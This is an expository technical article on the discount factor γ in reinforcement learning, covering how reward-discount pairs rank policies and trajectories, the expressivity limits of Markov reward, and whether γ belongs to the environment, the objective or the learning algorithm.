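# The discount factor as part of a reinforcement learning objective: what it lets a reward function express, and how it bears on finding aligned objectives

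## Rewards, discounts and what it means to express a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, designers usually multiply each one by a weight that shrinks with delay, and the discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how fast the weight shrinks. Designers tend to treat the reward function as the statement of what they want and give the discount factor much less thought, although the two together determine which behaviour counts as best.

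### The parts of the problem

At each step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and battery level, and takes an action. The environment then moves it to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions.

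A Markov reward function, R, assigns each step a number that depends only on that step's state, action and next state. If a designer wants the third visit to a room to earn less than the first, the state has to include a count of visits.

The return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each weighted by its discount. With rₜ for the reward at step t, counting from zero:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

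Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, divide a reinforcement learning problem into an environment and an objective. The environment consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. The objective is the reward-discount pair (R, γ). Not everyone treats γ as part of the objective, and much of the disagreement about discounting starts with this difference.

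### What γ does in numbers

The standard description, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted and one with γ near 1 gives the future more weight. If γ is below 1 and rewards stay within fixed bounds, the infinite sum of discounted rewards is also finite. At γ = 1, an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would have an infinite return, and so would an agent that earned 2, so comparing their returns would not rank one above the other.

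Values that look close together behave very differently:

| γ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that carry half the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 1,000 | 693 |

The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) interprets this as the expected number of steps before the process stops, if it has a 1−γ chance of stopping at each step whatever the agent does. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses "effective horizon" for the half-weight figure in the last column and calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon.

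"Horizon" is a slightly misleading word for either number, because rewards beyond it still count. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 1/(1−γ), and at γ = 0.99 the remaining weight falls to 1% only after about 460 steps. The horizon is also measured in steps, not seconds, so a robot that chooses 20 actions a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or five seconds.

### From a pair to a ranking

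A pair (R, γ) ranks trajectories by their returns. Policies and environments can both involve chance, so a policy usually produces a range of possible trajectories. The pair ranks policies by expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a small example with a self-driving car. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and crashing has −50. A gamble that ends in safe driving nine times out of ten and in a crash otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks below driving safely for certain and above staying parked.

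Changing the discount can reverse such a ranking even if R stays the same. Suppose a robot can either pick up a small parcel immediately, for a reward of 1, or walk down a corridor and pick up a large parcel at step 10, for a reward of 2. All other rewards are 0. The large parcel contributes 2γ¹⁰ to the return, which is 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99. The better policy is therefore to take the small parcel at γ = 0.9 and to walk to the large one at γ = 0.99. The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.933, where both policies have the same return.

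A designer who has to use γ = 0.9 can easily fix this by raising the reward for the large parcel to 3 (3 × 0.349 = 1.05, just enough). Fixes like this lead many people to assume that the discount doesn't affect what a designer can ask for. Whether a fix always exists is a harder question, and understanding what R and γ each contribute helps answer it.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes each transition, where a transition is a state, an action and a next state. For a policy π it is a list of numbers, one for each transition:

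m(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

Here P is the probability that the transition happens at step t when the agent follows π. The reason to care about this list is that it separates the reward from everything else. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all transitions, of the probability of the transition at that step times its reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add up over all steps, and swap the order of the two sums. The reward of each transition then comes out in front of its entry in m:

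expected return of π = Σ R(s, a, s′) · m(s, a, s′)

This is the dot product of two vectors, R and m. In the corridor, the walking policy's m has an entry of γ¹⁰ for the transition that picks up the large parcel. That entry is 0.349 at γ = 0.9 and 0.904 at γ = 0.99. The corresponding entry in R is 2 for both values of γ.

Geometrically, each policy is a point, R is a direction, and the pair (R, γ) ranks policies by how far along that direction their points lie. Changing γ moves the points, so a designer who controls only the reward function can choose the direction but not where the points are. There may be orderings of the points that no direction produces.

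*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a procedure. Its algorithm takes a discount factor and a set of policies the designer finds acceptable. It computes how often, with discounting, each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to look for a reward function whose dot product with these discounted visit frequencies is higher for the acceptable policies than for the others. If there is none, the algorithm reports failure.

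### Three things one may want to express

Sometimes the designer only wants to single out one best policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward function can always do this for a policy that picks one action in each state. The reward is +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. An agent that follows the policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal for any γ, and fixing the discount doesn't limit which of these policies the designer can single out.

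This ±1 reward requires the designer to already know the right behaviour in every state, which leaves little for the agent to work out. It also ranks the remaining policies badly. Abel and colleagues discuss a grid world with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and observe that naming the best policy doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The ±1 reward wrongly ranks standing still as worse. Suppose the agent's moves involve no chance. An agent that follows the correct route until the last moment and then steps into the fire, which ends the episode, earns +1 several times and −1 once. An agent that stands still at the start earns −1 forever, so it ranks lower at every discount below 1.

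That matters because training often stops short of the optimum. Subramani and colleagues give this as a reason to study a more demanding target, a ranking of all policies from best to worst. If the agent ends up with the tenth-best policy, the designer would want the objective to rank it above the hundredth-best.

A designer may also want to rank trajectories, the particular courses that events can take. For example, the agent might be told to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach some halfway point within twenty. When chance is involved, a ranking of trajectories doesn't determine a ranking of policies. If the return of a crash in the driving example changes from −50 to −100, safe driving still ranks above parking, and parking above crashing. But the expected return of the gamble falls from 4 to −1, which puts it below staying parked. The order of the three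 trajectories therefore doesn't tell us whether the designer prefers the gamble or staying parked.

How much the discount matters depends on the target, as a simple example shows. A dispenser has one state and two actions, taking a coin (reward c) and taking nothing (reward d). Its owner likes coins, so c is larger than d.

- **The best policy** is always to take the coin, and this holds at every γ.
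- **A ranking of stationary policies** compares different fixed probabilities p of taking the coin. The expected return is (pc + (1−p)d)/(1−γ), so a higher p ranks higher, again at every γ.
- **A ranking of trajectories** is another matter. Call "early" the trajectory with a coin at each of the first ten steps and nothing ever after, and "late" the one with nothing for ten steps and then a coin at every step forever. The return of "late" minus the return of "early" is (c − d)(2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1−γ).

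Many people would choose "late". At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so the factor 2γ¹⁰ − 1 is negative and the agent prefers "early" whenever c is larger than d. It prefers "late" only if c is below d, and then it avoids coins altogether. No Markov reward function at that discount can therefore make the agent prefer "late" while still favouring coins, but at γ = 0.99 any reward function that favours coins makes it prefer "late".

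The problem does not affect the policy ranking in this example because no deterministic stationary policy produces either trajectory. With more states it could, because two stationary policies can reach the same transition at different times. This would happen if the dispenser stood at the end of two corridors of different lengths.

### Objective spaces and aligned objectives

An objective space is the set of objectives a designer can choose from, for example all pairs (R, γ), or all reward functions R with γ fixed at 0.99. Its expressivity is the set of preference orderings that at least one of those objectives reproduces. When Subramani and colleagues measure the expressivity of ordinary discounted reward, they let both R and γ vary. Fixing γ leaves a subset of those objectives, so it cannot add orderings and may remove some. The dispenser example shows that it does remove some orderings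 over trajectories.

An aligned objective ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the people it serves do. Muslimani and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree and score it from −1 to 1 by comparing a person's ranking with the one that an objective induces. They call this the alignment of a reward function, but the ranking they score depends on the pair (r, γ), so the same reward function could get a different score under another discount factor.

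The expressivity of an objective space limits alignment. If no objective in the space ranks things as people do, neither thinking harder about rewards nor learning them from more human choices will find a fully aligned one there.

Optimism about reward functions usually rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number, the reward. The hypothesis does not specify how to weight that sum over time, so accepting it does not determine the discount factor γ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) counts the total over an episode, the discounted sum and the long-run average per step as versions of this objective, and gives the conditions preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

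People disagree about whether fixing γ in advance leaves some human preferences that no reward function can express, and about what a designer should do if it does. They disagree because they understand the discount differently. Some treat it as a fact about the environment, such as an interest rate or a chance that the process stops. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists both as cases where γ belongs to the problem description. Others treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm, which engineers adjust until training works. A third view is that the discount is part of the objective, along with the rewards, and should be chosen with as much care. A fourth is that a single constant may be too restrictive to capture what people want, and that the discount should vary with the state and action or be replaced by another formula.

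## The view that the discount belongs to the environment

In 2021, Abel and colleagues studied which tasks a Markov reward function can express. One of their assumptions was that "γ is part of the environment". The designer in their study is given the discount along with the states, actions and transition probabilities, and chooses only the reward function. A good argument for this assumption starts by constructing a discount from ordinary probabilities.

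### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount γ below 1 can be built into the transitions of any decision process by adding one extra state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. Each original transition has its probability multiplied by γ, and the remaining 1−γ becomes the probability of moving into the new state. For example, if a robot originally moved from the hall to the kitchen with probability 0.8 and stayed in the hall with probability 0.2, then at γ = 0.9 it reaches the kitchen with probability 0.72, stays in the hall with probability 0.18 and enters the new state with probability 0.1.

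Now add up the rewards in the new process without any discount. The agent collects the reward for each step before chance decides whether the process stops, so it always gets r₀. It gets r₁ only if the process continues after the first step, which has probability γ, and it gets rₜ with probability γᵗ. This gives

expected total reward before the stop = Σ γᵗ · (expected reward at step t in the original process)

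The right-hand side is the expected discounted return of the original process. The equality holds for every policy, so the ranking of policies is the same in both processes.

*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) concludes from this construction that the undiscounted total is the more general criterion. Discounting is the special case in which every state has the same chance of an exit, and an undiscounted total also covers problems where timing is irrelevant, such as maximising the probability of ever reaching a goal. If γ comes from this chance of an exit, it doesn't need to appear in the objective, because the transition probabilities already include it.

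The corridor example from earlier shows why this view is attractive. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step. It reaches the large parcel at step 10 with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so that parcel is worth 0.70 in expectation, and the small one, worth 1, is the better choice. If a designer sets γ to 0.99 because she likes large parcels, the robot will head for the large one and break down on the way about two times in three. She can use the reward function to set how much each parcel is worth to her, but the breakdown rate is a fact about the robot that doesn't depend on her preferences.

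### When the stopping is real

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* gives examples of stops that the agent doesn't control, such as someone shutting down a robot, an engine failing in bad weather, or an animal dying. Similarly, if rewards are sums of money, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, so a yearly γ of 0.95 means a rate of about 5.3%. In all of these cases, a designer could look up or measure γ.

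Often, though, the discount doesn't match any real chance of stopping. For γ = 0.99 to match, the earlier robot, which takes 20 actions a second, would have to last only five seconds on average. If it lasted a year on average, it would take about 630 million steps, and the matching discount would be roughly 0.9999999984. The same review calls a discount "artificial" if the environment has no such risk or interest rate and the designer adds γ to keep the sums finite. In that case, it treats γ as part of the solution method.

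Even a real risk of stopping gives a constant γ only if the chance of stopping is known and is the same in every state and for every action. It isn't the same for a robot that sometimes works near a staircase, where it is more likely to fall. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers a process that stops at a constant but unknown rate λ. If the designer's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the probability that the process is still running at time t is (β/(β+t))^α. No single γ reproduces this curve, because a process that has already run for a long time probably has a low stopping rate, so its estimated chance of stopping in the next moment declines over time.

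Impatience is a bigger problem for the view, because it is a fact about the person giving the instructions and the robot's surroundings don't determine it. The 2021 review nevertheless includes people's preference for early rewards among the things that an environment's own γ may encode. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step and its owner values a parcel 2% less for each step of delay. The right discount is then 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.970. Setting γ to 0.99, from the breakdown rate alone, assumes that the owner doesn't care when the parcel arrives, as long as it arrives.

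The equality also holds only for averages. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted return of exactly 10 at γ = 0.9. In the process with random stops, the agent's total averages 10, but one run in ten ends with a total of 1, and the standard deviation is about 9.5.

### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues frame their study as a thought experiment in which Alice has a task in mind and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They separate the question of what a task is from the question of how Alice conveys it to Bob, and they treat reward as an answer only to the second. Alice may think about her task in any terms she likes, and Abel and colleagues ask whether she can translate it into rewards.

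They consider three kinds of task, each with an exact condition for success:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice divides the deterministic policies, those that pick one definite action in each state, into good and bad. In the strict version, all good policies must have the same, highest expected return from the starting state. In a looser "range" version, the good policies may differ among themselves as long as each has a higher expected return than every bad one.
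- **An ordering of policies.** Alice states which policies are better than which, possibly leaving some pairs uncompared, and expected returns from the starting state must agree with her.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of N states and actions, and their discounted returns over those N steps must agree with her.

The stopping argument supports treating γ as given for the tasks about policies, where only expected returns count, but not for those about trajectories. In a trajectory of N steps, the process did not stop during those steps, so γ has no remaining risk to represent. If γ reflected only the chance of stopping, ten coins collected over ten steps would be worth ten coins. Discounting within a trajectory that has already happened makes sense only if later rewards are worth less to someone, as they are with interest or impatience.

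### The task with two good policies out of four

The central example has two states, left and right, and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the others are named the same way. Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂, so Bob should use each action in exactly one state, a pattern known as XOR ("exclusive or").

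Suppose first that Bob visits both states and that his actions don't affect how he moves. Let w_L and w_R be the discounted expected number of visits to each state, which are then the same for all four policies. The expected return of π₁₂ is w_L·R(left, 1) + w_R·R(right, 2), and the other three have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

because both sides contain each of the four rewards once, with the same weights. The two good policies therefore have the same average return as the two bad ones, so they can't both be better than both of them. Alice could pay for action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, which makes π₁₂ the best policy, but it also makes π₂₁ the worst. What she wants on the right depends on what Bob does on the left, and a Markov reward function can't take that into account.

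If Alice also accepts π₁₁, so that only π₂₂ is bad, the range version can be satisfied but the strict version cannot. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 satisfies the range version, because it gives all three good policies higher returns than π₂₂. The strict version fails because, if the three good policies have equal returns, the equation above forces π₂₂ to have the same return.

Theorem 4.1 shows that for each of the three kinds of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward function expresses. The XOR pattern proves all three cases. A more natural example is a grid world in which Bob may move in any direction as long as he always moves in the same one. If the state records only his position, rewards can't single out the four policies that each keep to one direction.

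The theorem is only that such cases exist. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate it as the claim that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest, so every set of acceptable policies is expressible.

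Some failures are also harmless. In another of the 2021 examples, Alice wants π₂₁ but not π₂₂, and Bob never reaches the right-hand state. He behaves identically under both policies, so no reward can give them different returns from the starting state.

### Finding a reward, or proving that there is none

The paper's linear program compares the good policies only with their neighbours, the bad policies that differ from a good one in exactly one state. It chooses rewards to maximise a margin ε, while giving all good policies the same return and every neighbour a return at least ε lower. If the largest ε isn't above zero, no suitable reward function exists.

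In the XOR task, both bad policies are neighbours. Each must have a return ε below the good policies' common return, so the two bad returns must sum to 2ε less than the two good returns. But the two sums are equal, so ε can't be above zero, and the algorithm correctly finds no solution.

Checking only the neighbours is enough, although with four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies and each differs from only eight others in a single state. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result, an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing one action at a time, without ever lowering the return. If it starts from a good policy, it can't leave the good set along the way, because it would have to move to a neighbour with a lower return. So some optimal policy is good. A path from a bad policy to this optimal policy has to enter the good set through a neighbour,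 so the bad policy is no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every good policy.

The same method works for the two kinds of ordering, with one inequality for each comparison that Alice makes. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, although a full ordering of policies can be enormous, since twenty states and four actions give about a trillion policies. The method also needs rewards that can take any numerical value. If only finitely many values are allowed, such as 0 and 1, designing rewards for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently.

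Treating γ as given is useful in practice here because each policy's discounted visit frequencies are then known numbers, which makes the constraints linear in the rewards. If γ were unknown, the constraints would also contain powers of γ. A designer can still run the program at several values of γ.

A failure may mean that the state leaves something out. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the algorithms to detect such omissions. In the grid world, adding Bob's first direction to the state would let Alice penalise any change from it.

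### One task in several environments

If Alice doesn't know which of several environments Bob will face, she can combine the inequalities from all of them into one linear program and find a single reward function that works in each, if one exists. Theorem 4.7 shows that one may not exist, even if the task can be expressed in each environment separately.

The proof in Abel and colleagues uses two environments with the same three states. From the start state, Bob moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In environment X, action 1 keeps him where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state. Environment Y swaps the effects of the two actions. Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In X this behaviour brings Bob to state 1 and keeps him there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In Y the same behaviour brings him to state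 2 and keeps him there, so Alice needs the opposite signs.

The example in this proof works only if rewards are restricted to states. If Alice can reward actions, she can assign a reward of 1 to the action she wants in each of the two states and −1 to the other, which works in both environments. The paper suggests that similar cases probably exist for rewards on actions, but it doesn't give one.

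The paper's definition of an environment allows two environments to differ only in γ. In the coin dispenser example from earlier, suppose Alice wants "late" to rank above "early", with both cut off after 100 steps. The reward function has to favour coins at γ = 0.99 and taking nothing at γ = 0.9, so no single reward function works in both environments. If γ is a fact about the environment, a designer who is unsure of its value may therefore be unable to write a reward function that is right whichever value is true.

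### How often reward falls short

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each, for both the strict and the range version. By default, the environments had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of actions, the number of states, γ, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

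In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, so the XOR task isn't an isolated case. More sets were expressible in the range version than in the strict one. The authors highlight that expressivity fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This fits the XOR example, since a reward that favors two good policies that differ in several states tends to favor unwanted mixtures of them too. The authors warn that such trends are likely specific to the environments they chose.

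Their written discussion draws no conclusion about γ, and the extended abstract leaves out that comparison. The experiment also couldn't show whether being free to choose γ helps. It measures the share of tasks that are expressible at each discount, and that share could stay the same while the tasks themselves change. A designer who can choose γ can express every task that is expressible at any of the available values, and the experiment doesn't measure how many tasks that is.

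A smaller experiment tested a reward function that the program had found. It used the earlier grid world with a goal and a fire, where Bob's moves now went sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never make a move that could slip Bob into the fire. With the program's rewards, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it kept learning policies slightly different from the ones Alice wanted. The paper partly attributes the fast learning to how much knowledge the set of acceptable policies already contains.

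### What Proposition 4.2 leaves open

Proposition 4.2 seems to answer the objection that Alice might do better if she could choose γ too. It states that there are tasks that no pair (R, γ) can express, and that some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice can choose the transition probabilities along with the reward.

The proof rests on the claim that the XOR task fails for every γ and every set of transition probabilities. The claim is correct, even without the simplifying assumption that Bob's actions leave his movements unchanged. Suppose π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal. If both policies visit both states, then each action is optimal in each state, so π₁₁ and π₂₂ are optimal as well. If one of them never reaches the right-hand state, changing its action there makes no difference, so a bad policy is also optimal. Neither case depends on the value of γ.

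But the XOR result covers only one task, and no discount works for that task, so it can't show that choosing γ adds nothing. That would require a proof that any task expressed by some pair (R, γ) can also be expressed by some reward function at the discount Alice was given. Other tasks can be expressed at some discounts but not at others. The coin dispenser is an example if Alice prefers both "late" to "early" and more coins to fewer.

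The gap is easier to see with transition probabilities. The other half of the proposition establishes the same thing about them as about γ, but nobody would conclude that they have no effect on which tasks a reward function can express. In the paper's own example with environments X and Y, changing the transitions reverses the rewards that Alice needs.

In their 2026 retrospective, Abel and Ho describe the discount differently from the 2021 list of assumptions. They compare a goal to a sentence, with rewards as its words. A rule for combining rewards over time turns them into a value, which gets its meaning from the preferences it represents. The discounted sum is one such rule, and they list others, including the average reward per step. On this account, γ is part of the language in which Alice writes her instructions, even if the 2021 study held it fixed. Abel and Ho also say that the field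 arguably chose these rules because they make values easy to compute.

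## The view that the discount is a setting of the learning algorithm

If researchers settled on the discounted sum mainly because it is easy to compute, as Abel and Ho suggest, then γ may have little to do with what anyone wants. On this view, people care about the total reward over a task, or the average reward per step if the task never ends, and engineers discount only because learning works better that way. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) write in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that the undiscounted total is the objective of interest in most applications. For example, researchers who train simulated robots commonly use γ = 0.99, which has an effective horizon of 100 steps, and then judge the robots by total reward over 1,000 steps.

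This view distinguishes the training discount, which is the γ inside the learning algorithm, from the evaluation discount, which people use to judge the resulting policy. Judging a policy by its total reward means using an evaluation discount of 1.

### Why a smaller discount makes learning easier

Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. This value equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows, so the algorithms start with guesses and repeatedly recompute each one from this formula. If every guess is within 10 of the truth and γ = 0.9, then after one sweep through the states every guess is within 9, because the only source of error is the guess for the next state, which is multiplied by γ. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes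 the strong convergence guarantees of these methods to this property. The guarantee doesn't hold at γ = 1. For example, if two states lead only to each other and give no reward, their true values are 0, but guesses of 10 for both never change.

A smaller discount factor γ also reduces noise in the return. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the return is 1/√(1−γ²).

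| γ | Sweeps that guarantee a tenfold cut in error | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 22.4 |

If one action gives an immediate reward 1 higher than another, an agent that compares sampled returns needs about 95 times as many samples to detect the difference at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9.

These advantages don't depend on anyone preferring early rewards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, with neural networks on complicated tasks, a γ below 1 generally gives more stable performance than γ = 1, even if the objective is undiscounted.

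### Overfitting to an imperfect model

An agent often has to plan with a model of its environment estimated from limited experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that, with such a model, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even when policies are evaluated over the longer horizon.

They explain this as overfitting, the tendency of a very flexible method to fit the noise in its data. They fix the reward function and count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so there is one such policy (assuming no ties). The set never shrinks as γ rises. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, a large enough γ brings in many policies. With ten states and two actions, it includes at least 256 of the 1,024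 possible policies. A small γ therefore leaves fewer policies that a learner could choose by mistake because of noisy data. This argument requires the rewards to be fixed. If they could vary too, any policy could be optimal at any γ, as the ±1 reward from earlier shows.

Jiang and colleagues then bound the loss in value, as measured with the evaluation discount γₑ, from planning with a training discount γ. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

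(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) · Rmax + 2Rmax / (1−γ)² · √( log(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n )

Here Rmax is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies just described, and n is the number of samples for each state and action. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong horizon, which falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ should rise as data accumulate.

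The bound is very loose, though. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples for each state-action pair, γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, it is at least 170 times Rmax, although no policy can lose more than 100 times Rmax. The bound explains the direction of the trade-off, but a designer couldn't use it to pick γ.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation discount to 0.99. For each environment, they generated 1,000 data sets of each size, ranging from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps each. The best training discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could only run a limited number of simulated trajectories. An intermediate planning depth scored best, and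 the best depth grew as the planner ran more trajectories.

If the model is accurate and the planner can solve it exactly, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is that it saves computation, and the resulting plan may be worse. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much worse the plan can be.

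### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in agents that learn values directly from experience, without a model. Such an agent can adjust its estimate V(s) after each step in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Take a training discount of 0.9 and an evaluation discount of 0.99. A little algebra gives

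r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s) = (1/1.1) · [1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s)]

The bracket contains the error at γ = 0.99 with rewards scaled up by 10%, plus a term, −0.1V(s), that pulls the estimate towards zero. So learning at 0.9 is exactly the same as learning at 0.99 with larger rewards, smaller adjustments and a penalty on large values. Adding such a penalty, known as regularisation, keeps estimates from fitting noise, and the penalty is stronger when γ is lower.

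Amit and colleagues predicted that the penalty would help less when some states are visited much more than others, because it acts only on states in the data and more strongly on those visited often. Their tests on random 4×4 grid worlds supported this. With an evaluation discount of 0.99 and little data, a lower training discount gave noticeably more accurate values, but the gain was smaller when visits were uneven. A standard penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well as lowering the discount.

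They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience, with 20 runs per setting, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience. The parameter penalty, with γ held at 0.999, did better than discounting on some tasks and worse on others.

This is good evidence that γ often works as a setting. If another penalty can have the same effect, a designer can stabilise learning without changing the discount. But the penalty from a low γ doesn't fade as data accumulate. With unlimited experience, an agent that trains at 0.9 and keeps a separate estimate for each state learns the correct values for 0.9, which are wrong for 0.99, so the designer has to raise γ to correct them.

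### Training with one discount and judging by another

Tang and colleagues tried the obvious fix for robots judged over 1,000 steps, raising the training discount γ from 0.99 to 0.999. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, this generally made performance worse. They suggest two possible causes. Raising γ adds noise, and it makes the differences between actions small compared with the values themselves.

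They also derived a series of corrections that converts values at one discount into values at a higher one. The first correction treats each later state's value at the lower discount, multiplied by the difference between the two discounts, as an extra reward. If the agent earns 1 at every step, its value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The extra reward is then 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 per step, which adds 90 when discounted at 0.99 and gives 190. Each further correction brings the estimate closer to 1,000 but also adds noise. In their experiments, an estimate that included the first correction with a weight of only 1% generally beat PPO at both 0.99 and 0.999, if they tuned this weight carefully.

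*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) argues that raising γ may not close the gap between maximizing total return and maximizing discounted return at all if the agent can return to the same states forever. In the paper's example, moving from state 1 to state 2 costs 1. From state 2, the agent can leave for good, which costs another 1, or go back to state 1 and earn γ. Each round trip loses 1−γ, so an agent that circles forever has a total return of minus infinity. But whatever γ is, the discounted return from state 2 is 0 for circling and −1 for leaving, so an agent that maximizes discounted return circles.

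However, the reward for going back is γ, so changing the discount also changes the environment. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the agent leaves once γ exceeds about 0.966. If it is fixed at 0.999, γ has to exceed about 0.9997. The example therefore shows only that each γ fails in some environment, not that every γ fails in the same one. This is still a practical problem, because a designer who doesn't know the size of the loss per round can't tell how high γ needs to be.

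Their general result is an upper limit on the total return that an agent loses by training with a discount. One term of this limit is proportional to 1−γ times the length of the longest possible trajectory, and better training can't reduce it. If trajectories can go on forever, the limit is infinite at every γ below 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small loss, though the actual loss may still be small.

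Yin and colleagues also tried keeping γ fixed and changing the rewards. Their method adds the same amount to every reward within a trajectory, chosen so that trajectories with a higher total return also have a higher discounted return. On simulated walking tasks of up to 8,000 steps, agents trained this way at γ = 0.99 ended up performing better than ordinary agents at both 0.99 and 0.999. However, the added amount depends on the whole trajectory, so the same step can earn different rewards on different occasions. A Markov reward function doesn't allow this, so the result doesn't prove that changing such a function can make up for a fixed discount.

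### Average reward for tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end, so their total reward may be infinite. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) argues that the objective in such tasks should be the average reward per step.

Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy under discounting, which is a policy with the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. But a neural network can't represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one may be better than another in some states and worse in others. The definition then doesn't identify a best policy among them.

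To compare them, a designer has to decide how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues propose weighting each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. If the agent starts in a state drawn at random with these frequencies, every later step has the same expected reward, r̄, and the discounted return averages

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ)

The discount only rescales the average reward, so policies rank the same at every γ. If an algorithm maximised this rescaled average, γ would be just a setting of the algorithm.

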